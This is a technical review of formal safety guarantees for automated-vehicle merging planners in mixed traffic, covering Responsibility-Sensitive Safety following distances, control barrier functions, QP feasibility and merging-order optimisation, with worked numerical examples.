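# Formal safety guarantees for learned driving policies, compared with optimisation-based and game-theoretic planners in mixed traffic

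## Planning in mixed traffic and what a safety proof says

In mixed traffic, software drives some of the vehicles and people drive the rest. Automated vehicles that exchange data with one another or with roadside equipment are called connected and automated vehicles (CAVs). Every automated vehicle's driving software includes a planner, which chooses the next manoeuvre or trajectory. Planners use different methods, which affect how good the plan is, how long it takes to compute and what can be proved about it.

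Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, divide the spread of automated vehicles into four phases, from roads with only human drivers to roads with none. They consider the two middle phases the hardest to model because interactions between different kinds of vehicle are complex and largely unknown. Most earlier studies covered either a single automated car among human drivers or a platoon of automated cars with almost no human drivers nearby.

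Merging onto a highway is a standard test case. *HCOMC* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes on-ramp areas as common bottlenecks for congestion and accidents. *Z-Merge* (2025) repeats estimates that merging accounts for 40 to 80 percent of US congestion and that about 1.7 percent of traffic deaths happen during lane changes or merges. The congestion range is too wide to rely on.

### One merge, three planners

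Suppose a CAV is merging from a ramp lane that ends in 200 m onto a highway with a single through lane. A second CAV is driving in the through lane, followed by a human driver and then more cars. The merging CAV can enter between the leading CAV and the human, or let the human pass and enter behind. The leading CAV can transmit its speed and plan, but the human driver transmits nothing and may open the gap, close it, or fail to notice the ramp.

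An optimising planner makes the choice by minimising an objective under constraints. The objective might add travel time to the discomfort of hard acceleration. The constraints are speed limits, the limits of the engine and brakes, and a minimum gap to each neighbouring vehicle. The planner computes the best trajectory that enters ahead of the human driver and the best one that enters behind, then picks the better of the two. In the simplest version, the human driver appears only as a forecast path, so if the forecast is wrong, the planner has solved the wrong problem. Practical systems often mix methods. Wang and colleagues, for example, combine a cooperative merging plan with a lane-changing game and a genetic algorithm that balances several objectives.

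A game-theoretic planner models other drivers as decision-makers instead of relying on a fixed forecast of their motion. Each driver has a cost that depends on everyone's moves, and the planner computes a combination of moves that is stable in some defined sense. In a Nash equilibrium, no driver can lower their own cost by changing only their own move. In a Stackelberg game, one player (the leader) moves first, expecting the other (the follower) to choose its best response. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, describes merging models of both kinds, including one for dense traffic in which the merging automated car is the leader and the car on the main lane is the follower. In a coalitional game, players may form groups that act together and share the resulting cost. All of these methods need a cost function for the human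 driver, which has to be estimated or assumed.

A learned planner is a policy in the form of a neural network. Di and Shi define a policy as any mapping from observed states to actions, which includes textbook car-following formulas, but a learned policy gets its mapping from training. In reinforcement learning, a simulator runs merges repeatedly, rewarding progress and penalising collisions, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to increase the reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) does this for several vehicles at once. *Z-Merge*, for example, uses MARL and splits the road into a pre-merging zone, a merging zone and the ramp, with a roadside unit supplying the learning vehicles with traffic data for each zone. On the road, a learned policy needs only one pass through the network per decision, and that pass need not include an explicit forecast of the human driver or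 a list of constraints that an engineer could inspect.

### Three yardsticks

The first yardstick is optimality, which depends on the objective and whose outcomes it counts. Suppose that entering ahead of the human saves the merging car 3 seconds but delays the human and five cars behind by 1 second each. This plan is better for the merging car, but it adds 3 seconds to the total travel time of the seven cars. Di and Shi find the same split in research, where transport engineers mostly study the performance of the whole traffic system and roboticists mostly study that of the vehicle. An equilibrium of a game differs from both kinds of optimum because it can leave every driver worse off than an agreement would have.

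Computation per decision is the second. At 30 m/s a car covers 3 m in a tenth of a second, so a planner that re-plans ten times a second has to finish within that time on every occasion, and a good average does not help in the one case that overruns. The trouble often lies in the order of entry. Suriyarachchi, Chandra and colleagues, in *GAMEOPT*, a 2022 paper on intersections without signals, count the possible orders for vehicles arriving on four arms. The same count for two merging streams of $n_1$ and $n_2$ cars is

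$$\frac{(n_1+n_2)!}{n_1!\,n_2!},$$

which gives 252 orders for five cars in each stream and 184,756 for ten. An exhaustive planner would solve one trajectory problem for each. Game-theoretic planners can have similar trouble; *How Do Autonomous Vehicles Decide?*, a review, warns that they may run too slowly for real-time use, above all in intricate scenes. A trained network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic every time.

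The remaining criterion is verifiable safety, which is whether someone can show, from a written model and assumptions, that the planner preserves a written property. A planner may drive safely for years and still do badly on this criterion, because nobody can say why it is safe or where it would stop being safe.

### The parts of a guarantee

A requirement that a robot "behave as desired" is too vague to prove. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) makes it precise with a model of how the system can pass from state to state and a specification that separates acceptable behaviours from unacceptable ones. On a road, the model must also cover other drivers, and the specification must include a duration. A formal guarantee about driving must therefore state its model of motion, its assumptions about other drivers, its safety property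 and its time horizon, or readers cannot tell what it covers.

The motion model usually treats a car as a point on a line with a position, a speed and a bounded acceleration. It either omits tyre friction, slope and brake temperature or accounts for them only through the bound on acceleration.

A safety proof has to make assumptions about other road users. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, describe a car in the middle lane of a highway with vehicles on every side. If those vehicles steer into it, the car can do nothing to prevent a crash, and a rule against ever being in that position would keep it parked. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives the example of a comet that hits the car in front and stops it instantly. A useful proof excludes the comet but covers emergency braking. Deciding where to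 draw the line between them takes a judgement about traffic that mathematics cannot supply.

Most safety proofs establish a weaker property than "no collision". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes a crash, and concede that no car can be guaranteed never to be in one. A proof about following distance covers collisions with the car ahead, but not with a vehicle approaching from behind.

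A safety guarantee depends on the time horizon it covers. The temporal logics that Manganaris and colleagues survey have separate operators for "always" and "throughout this interval", and a guarantee of the second kind does not rule out a collision just after the interval ends. For example, a trajectory can be free of collisions for the next five seconds and end at full speed one metre behind a stationary lorry.

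Proofs for unlimited time avoid this problem by using sets of traffic states. The safe set contains all states that satisfy the safety requirement, and a set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves. The requirement "the gap is positive" does not define an invariant set, as the lorry example shows. The prover has to find a stricter requirement that also accounts for speed, and show that the controller preserves it. One tool for this is the control barrier function, which limits how fast an action may reduce the safety margin. Proofs with a finite horizon use reachable sets, which contain every position another car could occupy by a given time.

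### A worst-case following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye, illustrates all four parts in a few lines. Two cars drive in the same direction in one lane, the follower at speed $v_r$ and the leader at $v_f$. The leader brakes at $b_f$, the hardest braking the assumptions permit. The follower takes time $\rho$ to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at $a$ during that time. It then brakes at $b_r$, the rate it is guaranteed to achieve.

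During the response time the follower covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaches the speed $v_r + a\rho$. A car that brakes at a constant rate $b$ from speed $v$ needs $v^2/2b$ to stop. The follower therefore needs $(v_r+a\rho)^2/2b_r$ more, while the leader travels $v_f^2/2b_f$ before it stands still. The follower stops short of the leader if the initial gap is larger than the difference:

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right).$$

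This compares only the resting positions, so the derivation must also rule out a collision before the cars stop. If $b_r$ is smaller than $b_f$, the follower is faster after the two speeds are equal, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the guarantee from one braking manoeuvre to unlimited time by adding a rule of conduct, the proper response. While the gap exceeds $d_{\min}$, the follower may drive as it likes within its acceleration limit. When the gap falls to $d_{\min}$, the follower has $\rho$ seconds to react and then must brake at $b_r$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Induction over the dangerous episodes shows that no collision occurs in any of them. As Hasuo notes, the rule lets the car answer a question about the future by checking a condition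 now.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the same result in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Their proof rests on an invariant, a condition that every round of the control loop preserves:

$$x_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2b_r} \;\le\; x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}, \qquad x_r \le x_f,$$

where $x_r$ and $x_f$ are the positions of the two cars. In words, the follower's stopping point does not lie beyond the leader's earliest stopping point. The left side changes at the rate $v_r(1 + \dot v_r/b_r)$, which is zero or negative whenever the follower brakes at $b_r$ or harder. By the same calculation the right side cannot fall while the leader brakes no harder than $b_f$. The states that satisfy the condition are a forward invariant part of the safe set. Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the formula is tight: shorten the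 gap by any amount, however small, and some permitted behaviour ends in a crash. Better algebra will not shorten the distance, then. Only different assumptions will.

### What the assumptions cost

Suppose both cars are driving at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The follower takes 0.5 s to respond and accelerates at 3 m/s² during that time, and the leader can brake at 8 m/s². The follower travels 15.4 m before it brakes and reaches 31.5 m/s. The leader needs 56.3 m to stop. If the follower is guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², it needs another 62.0 m to stop, so the safe gap is 15.4 + 62.0 − 56.3, or about 21 m. If only 4 m/s² is guaranteed, the follower needs another 124.0 m, and the safe gap is about 83 m.

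The planner is the same in both cases, but the time gap between the cars rises from 0.7 s to 2.8 s. With cars 5 m long, a lane at these spacings carries about 4,100 vehicles an hour in the first case and 1,200 in the second. To enter with a safe gap on both sides, the merging CAV needs about 47 m between two cars on the main lane in the first case and about 171 m in the second, assuming the car behind has the same brakes and reactions. Few human drivers leave 171 m open in busy traffic, and when one does, other cars will move into the space.

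The table gives the formula's result at 30 m/s for other values, two sets of which come from the literature.

| Values | Response time | Acceleration during it | Follower's assured braking | Leader's hardest braking | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 21 m |
| Leader with better brakes | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 32 m |
| Leader stops instantly | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | unlimited | 77 m |
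| Follower with weaker brakes | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 83 m |
| Example quoted by Hasuo | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 70 m |
| Driver model in UN Regulation 157 | 0.75 s | none | 4 m/s² | 7 m/s² | 73 m |

The last row follows the specification in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) and includes a standstill distance of 2 m. The driver model in that row is a benchmark for what a competent and careful human could have avoided, and it treats the distance as a graded risk score instead of a hard limit. Learned planners also use safe distances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) defines its safe distance by assuming that the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can.

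An engineer cannot simply choose the row with the shortest gap. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, list conditions that can weaken the follower's braking: overheated or wet brakes, worn tyres, a downhill slope, or a curve, which uses up grip needed for braking. The leader's braking limit is also unknown. Most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, about 9.8 m/s², but those with better tyres or upgraded brakes can exceed it. Assuming the worst value everywhere would require a car on dry, flat asphalt to keep the gap needed on an icy hill. They propose instead to divide the operating conditions into small regions, each with its own strict bounds and its own proof. The uncertainty is then whether the car has correctly identified the region it is in. *VLM-CASE* (2026) similarly adapts the bounds to conditions, but does so continuously.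 It sets the assumed braking to the friction coefficient times gravity, up to the mechanical limit, so a coefficient of 0.4 gives 3.9 m/s² and roughly the 83 m gap. It also lengthens the gap when visibility is poor.

Koopman and colleagues also found a gap in the formula that matters for CAVs. Suppose the leading CAV guarantees never to brake harder than 6 m/s², while the follower brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a safe following distance of 2.4 m, but the follower needs 6.2 m because the cars come closest mid-manoeuvre, while both are still moving. The original lemma does not cover this case, since it applies only when the follower has the weaker brakes. Using the formula without checking that condition can therefore lead to a crash.

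Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulation to set the values, because they determine what one driver may expect of another. Industry has partly addressed this through a standard, IEEE 2846, on the assumptions about other road users used in safety models for automated driving. The engineering association IEEE (2026) maintains the standard and amended it in May 2026 to cover further scenarios and kinds of road user. Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia are among the working group's voting members.

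### Proof, runtime check and statistics

A proof made before driving covers every case that the model allows, including cases nobody thought to test. It does not cover a vehicle ahead that brakes at 9 m/s² if the model assumes a maximum of 8 m/s².

A check made while driving can catch some of this. Strauss and Mitsch used a tool that converts the verified model into an arithmetic formula over two successive measured states. If the formula holds, the model permits the step between those states, and the proof covers it. In one of their simulations, the follower's faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have started to brake. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, early enough that the proper response would have prevented the collision that followed. The check doesn't require knowing how the planner reached its decision, which makes it attractive for neural networks.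 But it depends on the sensors, and an alarm helps only if a safe action still exists.

Statistical evidence of safety needs no model of traffic, but collecting it takes a vast amount of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal crash per million hours of driving and want automated cars to be a thousand times safer, which means one per billion hours. At 30 miles an hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles. Even driving that far without a fatal crash would not prove that a system meets the target, because a system with twice the target rate would still have about a 14 percent chance of doing the same. In their view, any change to the planning code also restarts the count. The arithmetic is right, but the problem is most severe for fatal crashes. Non-fatal crashes are far more common, so measuring their rate takes far fewer miles.

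Searching for failures, which Manganaris and colleagues call falsification, is a form of testing. It can prove that a system has a fault, but not that it has none. RSS also needs statistics on how often real drivers brake harder than 8 m/s² and how often a car's own brakes deliver less than their assured rate, though these are easier to estimate than the rate of fatal crashes. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, usually needs all three kinds of evidence.

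### A common rating of the families

Suriyarachchi and colleagues rated the main methods for handling intersections without signals on four criteria: safety (preventing collisions), efficiency (using the intersection's full capacity), fairness (treating all vehicles equitably), and real-time use (computing fast enough to react to changing traffic).

| Approach | Safety | Efficiency | Fairness | Real time |
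|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auctions | no | no | yes | yes |
| Game theory | no | no | yes | no |
| Optimisation | yes | yes | no | no |
| Deep learning | no | yes | no | yes |
| GAMEOPT | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The last row is the paper's own system. An auction fixes the order of entry, which avoids searching through all possible orders. An optimiser then computes speeds for that order, in 1.16 milliseconds on average with more than 10,000 vehicles an hour. A table in which only the new method passes every test deserves some caution. The table also simplifies the paper's text, which describes optimisers that do run in real time but drop constraints or handle only a few vehicles on single-lane roads.

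The "yes" under safety needs careful reading for mixed traffic. *GAMEOPT* assumes that every vehicle is automated, obeys the speeds it receives and communicates without delay, so its guarantee does not cover traffic with human drivers. Still, the table reflects a view many engineers would recognise, that optimisation is safe but slow, games are fair but slow, and learning is fast but lacks guarantees. An optimising merge controller that respected all its constraints within a millisecond would count against that view, as would a learned controller with a safety proof.

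## Optimal merging with control barrier functions

Researchers at Boston University have developed an optimising merge controller that runs in real time and has a safety proof. Each CAV computes the trajectory it would drive if nothing were in its way. It then follows that trajectory as closely as safety allows by solving a small quadratic program (QP) at every time step. The proof uses a control barrier function (CBF) and assumes several conditions, some of which fail once a human driver joins the traffic.

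### The ideal trajectory

Xiao and Cassandras (2018), in *Decentralized Optimal Merging Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, posed the problem for two single-lane roads that meet at a merging point. The last $L$ metres of each road form a control zone in which no car overtakes, and every car is a CAV. A roadside coordinator numbers the cars as they enter the zone, and they pass the merging point in that first-in, first-out (FIFO) order. The coordinator otherwise only passes on information. Each CAV computes its own motion and needs data about at most two others, the car ahead in its lane and the car numbered just before it, which may be on the other road.

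The model has no steering. A car has a position $x$ and a speed $v$, and its controller chooses the acceleration $u$. The cost to minimise is

$$J = \beta\,(t^m - t^0) + \int_{t^0}^{t^m} \tfrac12 u^2\,dt,$$

where $t^0$ is the time of entry, $t^m$ is the time at the merging point and $\beta$ is the weight on travel time. The squared acceleration stands in for energy use.

If no constraint is active, the optimal acceleration is linear in time, $u^*(t) = at + b$, so speed is quadratic and position is cubic. The acceleration must reach zero at the merging point, so the CAV accelerates hardest on entry and then gradually less. For example, in a 400 m zone with an entry speed of 20 m/s and $\beta$ of about 1.6, the CAV starts at 0.94 m/s² and merges after 16 s at 27.5 m/s, whereas holding 20 m/s would take 20 s. Finding this trajectory requires solving five algebraic equations once, on entry.

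The constraints are limits on speed and acceleration and a minimum gap $z$ to the car ahead,

$$z \ge \varphi v + \delta,$$

where $\varphi$ is normally 1.8 s and $\delta$ allows for the length of the cars. At the moment of merging, the same gap must separate the CAV from the car that merges just before it. Xiao and Cassandras also solved the problem with the gap constraint exactly, by joining stretches of free driving to stretches at the minimum gap. But as Xu, Xiao and Cassandras (2022), in *Feasibility Guaranteed Traffic Merging Control Using Control Barrier Functions*, point out, this calculation becomes too slow for real-time use once safety constraints become active. On a busy ramp that is most of the time.

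### The barrier condition

Xiao, Cassandras and Belta (2020), in *Bridging the Gap between Optimal Trajectory Planning and Safety-Critical Control*, kept the ideal trajectory as a reference and left safety to CBFs. Let $b$ be a function of the traffic state that measures the safety margin, so that the safe set is the set of states with $b \ge 0$. Then $b$ is a CBF if, at every state in the safe set, some permitted control satisfies

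$$\dot b + \gamma(b) \ge 0,$$

where $\gamma$ is a strictly increasing function with $\gamma(0) = 0$. The usual choice is $\gamma(b) = kb$, with a barrier gain $k$ measured per second. The margin may then shrink, but no faster than $k$ times what is left of it.

A controller that always satisfies this condition makes the safe set forward invariant. To see why, multiply the condition by $e^{kt}$. The left side becomes the derivative of $e^{kt}b$, which therefore never falls, and so

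$$b(t) \ge b(0)\,e^{-kt}.$$

A margin that starts at zero or above can approach zero but never drop below it.

For the gap constraint the margin is $b = z - \varphi v - \delta$. If the car ahead drives at $v_p$, the margin changes at the rate $v_p - v - \varphi u$, and the condition becomes

$$\varphi u \;\le\; v_p - v + k\,(z - \varphi v - \delta).$$

This upper limit on the acceleration is linear in $u$, so at each time step the CAV can solve a QP for the acceleration closest to the reference, subject to the barrier conditions and its engine and brake limits. A further soft constraint, which the CAV can violate for a penalty, pulls the speed towards the ideal one.

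The gap requirement at the merging point applies at a single instant, whereas a CBF has to work continuously. Xiao and colleagues therefore replace the fixed 1.8 s with a headway that grows in proportion to distance travelled, from zero on entry to 1.8 s at the merging point, so the CAV opens the gap gradually. The barrier condition is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so the CAV sometimes brakes earlier than the gap rule alone would require, which reduces performance.

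### A QP with no solution

In this example, $k = 1$ per second, $\delta$ is zero and the gap is measured from bumper to bumper. A CAV is driving at 20 m/s, 40 m behind another car. The required gap is 1.8 × 20 = 36 m, so the margin is 4 m.

If the car ahead is driving at 15 m/s, the condition is $1.8u \le 15 - 20 + 4 = -1$, and the CAV must brake at about 0.6 m/s² or more. If the car ahead is driving at only 5 m/s, the condition is $1.8u \le 5 - 20 + 4 = -11$, and the CAV must brake at about 6.1 m/s² or more. If it can brake at no more than 5 m/s², the QP has no solution and the guarantee no longer holds.

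That does not yet mean a crash. If the CAV brakes at 5 m/s² immediately and the slow car holds its speed, the margin falls to 0.4 m after 1.2 s and then recovers, so the CAV never breaks the 1.8 s rule. If the slow car also brakes at 5 m/s², the margin reaches zero after two thirds of a second. The proof covers neither case, and the CAV's next action depends on the fallback the programmer wrote.

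The problem comes from the choice of safe set. The 1.8 s rule depends only on the follower's speed, whereas the worst-case distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also depends on the leader's. A car travelling at 30 m/s satisfies the 1.8 s rule when it is 54 m behind a stationary lorry, but braking at 5 m/s² it needs 90 m to stop. The set $b \ge 0$ therefore includes states from which a crash is unavoidable, so no controller can make it forward invariant. Strictly, $b$ is no longer a CBF once braking is limited, because at some states in the set no permitted control satisfies the CBF condition.

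### Keeping the next step solvable

The controller lacks recursive feasibility, the guarantee that if a safe action exists now, one will exist at every later step. Xu and colleagues call the plain QP myopic because it covers a single time step. They address this by adding one constraint for each CBF.

The barrier condition and the limit on acceleration both bound $u$ from above, so they can never conflict. Only the braking limit can cause trouble. Write $u_{\min}$ for the hardest braking, a negative number. A solution exists if braking that hard satisfies the barrier condition:

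$$v_p - v + kb + \varphi\,|u_{\min}| \ge 0.$$

While the margin $b$ is not negative, this holds whenever $v - v_p \le \varphi|u_{\min}|$. The CAV must not close on the car ahead faster than 1.8 s times its maximum braking deceleration. For a car that can brake at 5 m/s², that limit is 9 m/s, so in the example a closing speed of 5 m/s is acceptable and one of 15 m/s is not.

Xu and colleagues treat this limit on closing speed as a second barrier, which gives the added constraint

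$$u \;\le\; u_p + k\,\bigl(\varphi|u_{\min}| - (v - v_p)\bigr),$$

where $u_p$ is the acceleration of the car ahead. When the closing speed is at its limit, the CAV has to brake at least as hard as the car ahead. It always can if the car ahead has no stronger brakes. Since the added constraint is another upper bound on $u$, it cannot conflict with the others. A solvable QP therefore leads to a solvable QP at the next step, and induction extends this to the whole control zone.

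The proof needs three assumptions. All the cars must share the same maximum braking, which they can agree on by radio and which every car must be able to reach. The time step must be small enough. And each car must enter the zone with a sufficient gap and without closing too fast. This last condition is hard to meet for cars from different roads. With a 400 m zone, a CAV that enters at 20 m/s must be at least 1.8 m/s slower than the car it will follow through the merge. To meet this condition, Xu and colleagues add a stretch of road upstream, a "feasibility enforcement zone", where the cars adjust before the guarantee begins.

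They tested the repair in a simulated 400 m zone, limiting braking to 2 m/s² so that conflicts were likely. They ran the plain controller, noted which cars' QPs became infeasible, and repeated two of those cases with the added constraints. In the first, CAV 25 was following CAV 24 on the same road. Its plain QP became infeasible 85 s into the simulation, and the car broke the gap rule even though the program then applied full braking. With the added constraint, it slowed down earlier and kept the gap. In the second, CAV 17 had to merge behind a car from the other road. The plain QP became infeasible after 63 s, leading to a potential crash at the merging point at 66 s. The repaired version avoided it. These two hand-picked cases don't show how often the plain controller fails, but the claim of feasibility rests on the proof.

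### Safety between time steps

The assumption about the time step matters because a QP enforces the barrier condition only at the instant the CAV solves it. The CAV then holds its acceleration constant while the gap and the speeds change, so the condition can fail before the CAV solves the next QP.

*Optimal Control of Connected Automated Vehicles with Event-Triggered Control Barrier Functions* (Sabouni, Cassandras and colleagues, 2022) removes the fixed time step. It draws a box around the current state of the CAV and of each relevant car, for example 1.5 m either way in position and 0.5 m/s either way in speed. The QP then uses the worst value that each term of the barrier condition can take within the boxes, so its solution remains safe as long as all the cars stay inside them. The CAV solves a new QP only when one of the cars reaches the edge of its box. Bigger boxes mean fewer QPs but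 more cautious driving, because the worst case is more pessimistic.

In the simulations, cars arrived randomly at a 400 m zone, travelling at 15 to 20 m/s, and could brake at up to 5.9 m/s². The table compares a fixed step of 0.05 s with the event-triggered scheme, using the box sizes above. The weight on travel time ranges from 0 to 1.

| Weight on travel time | QP solved | Number of QPs | QPs with no solution | Mean travel time | Mean fuel use (model's units) |
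|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | every 0.05 s | 35,443 | 315 | 19.42 s | 31.61 |
| 0.1 | at events | 17,853 | 42 | 19.61 s | 31.77 |
| 0.5 | every 0.05 s | 26,726 | 341 | 14.63 s | 56.93 |
| 0.5 | at events | 13,764 | 20 | 15.05 s | 53.65 |

Triggering updates by events halved the computation and removed most of the failures, but trips took 1 to 3 percent longer. The remaining failures come from conflicts with the braking limit, which changing the timing of updates cannot resolve. Preventing them requires constraints of the kind that Xu and colleagues derived, and in 2022 the group was still working on combining those constraints with event triggering.

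An unsolvable QP does not always lead to a broken gap rule, so Sabouni and colleagues also tracked the gaps in a run with 12 CAVs. With the fixed time step, one car broke the rule. They then added random errors of up to 2 m/s to the rate at which position changed and up to 0.2 m/s² to the acceleration. The fixed-step controller again broke constraints for three different cars, while the event-triggered controller broke none.

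In a follow-up with the same main title, *Optimal Control of Connected Automated Vehicles with Event-Triggered Control Barrier Functions*, Sabouni, Ahmad and colleagues (2023) ran the controller on small wheeled robots. The control zone was 3.04 m long, the top speed was 1 m/s, and the required gap was 15 cm plus the distance travelled in 0.18 s. An external tracking system measured positions 30 times a second, a laptop acted as coordinator, and each robot solved its own QPs on board. In one experiment, five robots merged and kept every required gap. In another, two robots started from positions chosen to provoke a failure. The fixed-step controller violated the required merging gap, while the event-triggered controller kept it with both box sizes tested. The event-triggered method works only if the boxes are at least as large as the measurement error.

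The robot experiments show that the method tolerates real sensor noise and runs on modest hardware. However, a few runs below walking pace cannot establish a failure rate, and every robot ran the same program.

### The order of entry

"Optimal" here means only that each car in the queue, in turn, minimises its own cost given the trajectories of the cars ahead. No car takes into account the delay it causes to those behind, and the method does not optimise the order. Xiao and Cassandras adopted FIFO for simplicity and often for fairness, and mention schemes that re-sort the queue as cars arrive. FIFO can be wasteful because a fast, heavy lorry has to brake if a slow, light car enters just before it on the other road.

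Choosing the best merging order is a combinatorial problem. Two streams of ten cars can merge in 184,756 orders, and adding one car to each stream multiplies that number by almost four. At a millisecond per order, an exhaustive search would take about three minutes for ten cars in each stream and 43 hours for fifteen. *Energy-efficient Merging of Connected and Automated Vehicles using Control Barrier Functions* (Rajakumar Deshpande and Jankovic, 2025) describes the problem as convex when the order is fixed, with computational effort that grows polynomially with the number of vehicles, whereas the effort grows exponentially when the order is free. Some planners use mixed-integer programs, which combine yes-or-no choices with continuous ones, and reduce the options by grouping cars into platoons. Grouping the ten cars in each stream into pairs leaves 252 orders, but it rules out any order that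 splits a pair.

A March 2025 controller by two engineers at Southwest Research Institute in the United States has no constraint that fixes which vehicle goes first. It treats each vehicle as a disc and requires every pair of discs to stay apart, with a 10 percent margin. For 20 vehicles that makes 190 constraints, and the number grows only with the square of the number of vehicles. Two cars heading for the same spot both begin to slow down, and if they were perfectly matched they could stall. But that balance is unstable, so any small lead grows until one car is clearly ahead.

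In the March version, which is centralised, every vehicle runs a copy of the same program, which computes the speeds of all of them. *Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Rajakumar Deshpande and Jankovic, October 2025) presents a decentralised version. Each CAV still computes an action for every vehicle but carries out only its own. It then compares the others' actions with its predictions and feeds the difference back into its constraints as a correction. The method needs no roadside coordinator, only the standard safety message that connected vehicles broadcast ten times a second. With the paper's tuning, a small lead grows tenfold in about 1.4 s. The slowest QP for 20 vehicles took 12 ms on a laptop.

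In 500 simulated merges, each with ten vehicles per road entering at 20 to 25 m/s, neither this controller nor a FIFO controller caused a collision. The heaviest vehicles could weigh up to four times as much as the lightest. Dropping the fixed order cut total energy losses from 251 to 192 watt-hours per kilometre, or about 23 percent, and braking losses by more than 46 percent. Average speed rose from 20.9 to 22.1 m/s, while the time until the last vehicle had merged fell by only 1.4 s, or 3.5 percent. FIFO did better in a few runs where the vehicles started almost symmetrically. In the March study, where every vehicle weighed the same, losses still fell by about 14 percent, so the energy saving does not depend on sparing heavy vehicles.

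These gains may not carry over to the Boston controller, because the spacing rules differ so much. The discs have radii of 2 to 4 m, so the centres of two vehicles may come within 5 to 9 m of each other. The simulated roads together delivered 2,200 to 2,400 vehicles an hour to one lane, but a lane that keeps a 1.8 s headway carries at most 2,000.

A further test shows how much the guarantee depends on cooperation. In each of 100 runs, one vehicle in the middle of the traffic lost power and coasted to a standstill. Collisions occurred in all 100 runs with the centralised controller, which still assumed the broken vehicle would follow its instructions, and in 7 with the decentralised one. That is a large improvement, but coasting is gentle compared with what a human driver may do, and the vehicles had no other collision-avoidance system.

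### Human drivers as disturbances

*Decentralized On-Ramp Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) adapted the CBF approach to mixed traffic. It treats human drivers as disturbances and does not try to predict them. Every 0.1 s, the CAV measures the human-driven car again, assumes that car will hold its speed until the next measurement, and solves a new QP. An extra barrier reserves the distance the CAV would need to slow to the speed of the car ahead. Each step took less than 4 ms.

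The constant-speed assumption causes little error within a single step. A human who brakes at 8 m/s² for 0.1 s ends up 4 cm short of the predicted position. The basic barrier condition also needs no model of the human driver, because it depends on the speed of the car ahead, which the CAV can measure, and not on that car's acceleration. As long as the QP has a solution, the gap is safe whatever the human does, apart from the small errors that build up between measurements.

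Whether the QP has a solution depends partly on the human's acceleration. The constraint that Xu and colleagues added contains $u_p$, and their proof assumes that the car ahead cannot brake harder than the CAV. Suppose a CAV with the basic barrier condition can brake at up to 5 m/s² and is driving at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a human at the same speed. The human then brakes at 8 m/s², so the proof does not apply. The condition allows the CAV to stay at 20 m/s for the first 0.4 s, then requires it to brake increasingly hard. About 1.7 s after the human starts braking, the required braking exceeds 5 m/s² and the QP has no solution. If the CAV then brakes as hard as it can, it breaks the 1.8 s rule half a second later, but the long headway lets it stop about 6 m short of the other car.

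Liu and colleagues simulate nothing so severe. In their three-vehicle scenario, the human-driven car's speed varies smoothly between 19.2 and 20.8 m/s, and its acceleration never exceeds about 0.25 m/s². In a larger scenario with 30 vehicles, a standard car-following formula controls all the human-driven cars except the first. The results from this scenario measure efficiency in calm traffic. Mean travel time fell from 23.4 s with human drivers only to 22.4 s with three CAVs and 21.6 s with six. Battery energy use fell by 46 percent with three CAVs and 23 percent with six.

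Xiao and colleagues treat disturbances more formally. If the disturbance has a known bound, the controller can subtract its worst possible effect from the barrier condition, and the guarantee still holds. With the error bounds from the 12-car test, the CAV behind a car at 15 m/s would have to brake at 1.9 m/s² instead of 0.6. If no bound is known, the guarantee is weaker, because the gap rule may fail and the controller can only try to restore it as fast as possible. For human drivers, someone has to choose the bound, and a large one makes the CAV drive too cautiously.

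Liu and colleagues impose a FIFO merging order on every vehicle, but a human driver has no radio link and may not know that a queue exists. *Optimal Safe Sequencing and Motion Control for Mixed Traffic Roundabouts* (2025) explains why more constraints cannot fix this. A CAV due to merge behind a human keeps the gap through its own constraint, but when the human is due to merge behind the CAV, the constraint would have to apply to the human, who may accelerate and go first. The paper therefore computes a safe merging sequence together with the CAVs' accelerations.

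*Merging control in mixed traffic with safety guarantees* (Sabouni, Ahmad and colleagues, 2023) had already applied this idea to highway merging. At each time step, a coordinator picks the best merging sequence that the CAVs can bring about without knowing how the humans drive. Each CAV then plans over a short horizon under CBF constraints that depend on the sequence. In simulation, this outperformed the common rule that the car closest to the merging point goes first, at every share of CAVs in the traffic. *Mixed Traffic* (2025) takes a related approach at intersections with smart traffic lights, where cars may turn right on red. It guarantees safety without a model of the other vehicle, guarantees that the controller always has a feasible solution, and tests the result in simulation.

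## A coalitional game for merging on a multi-lane road

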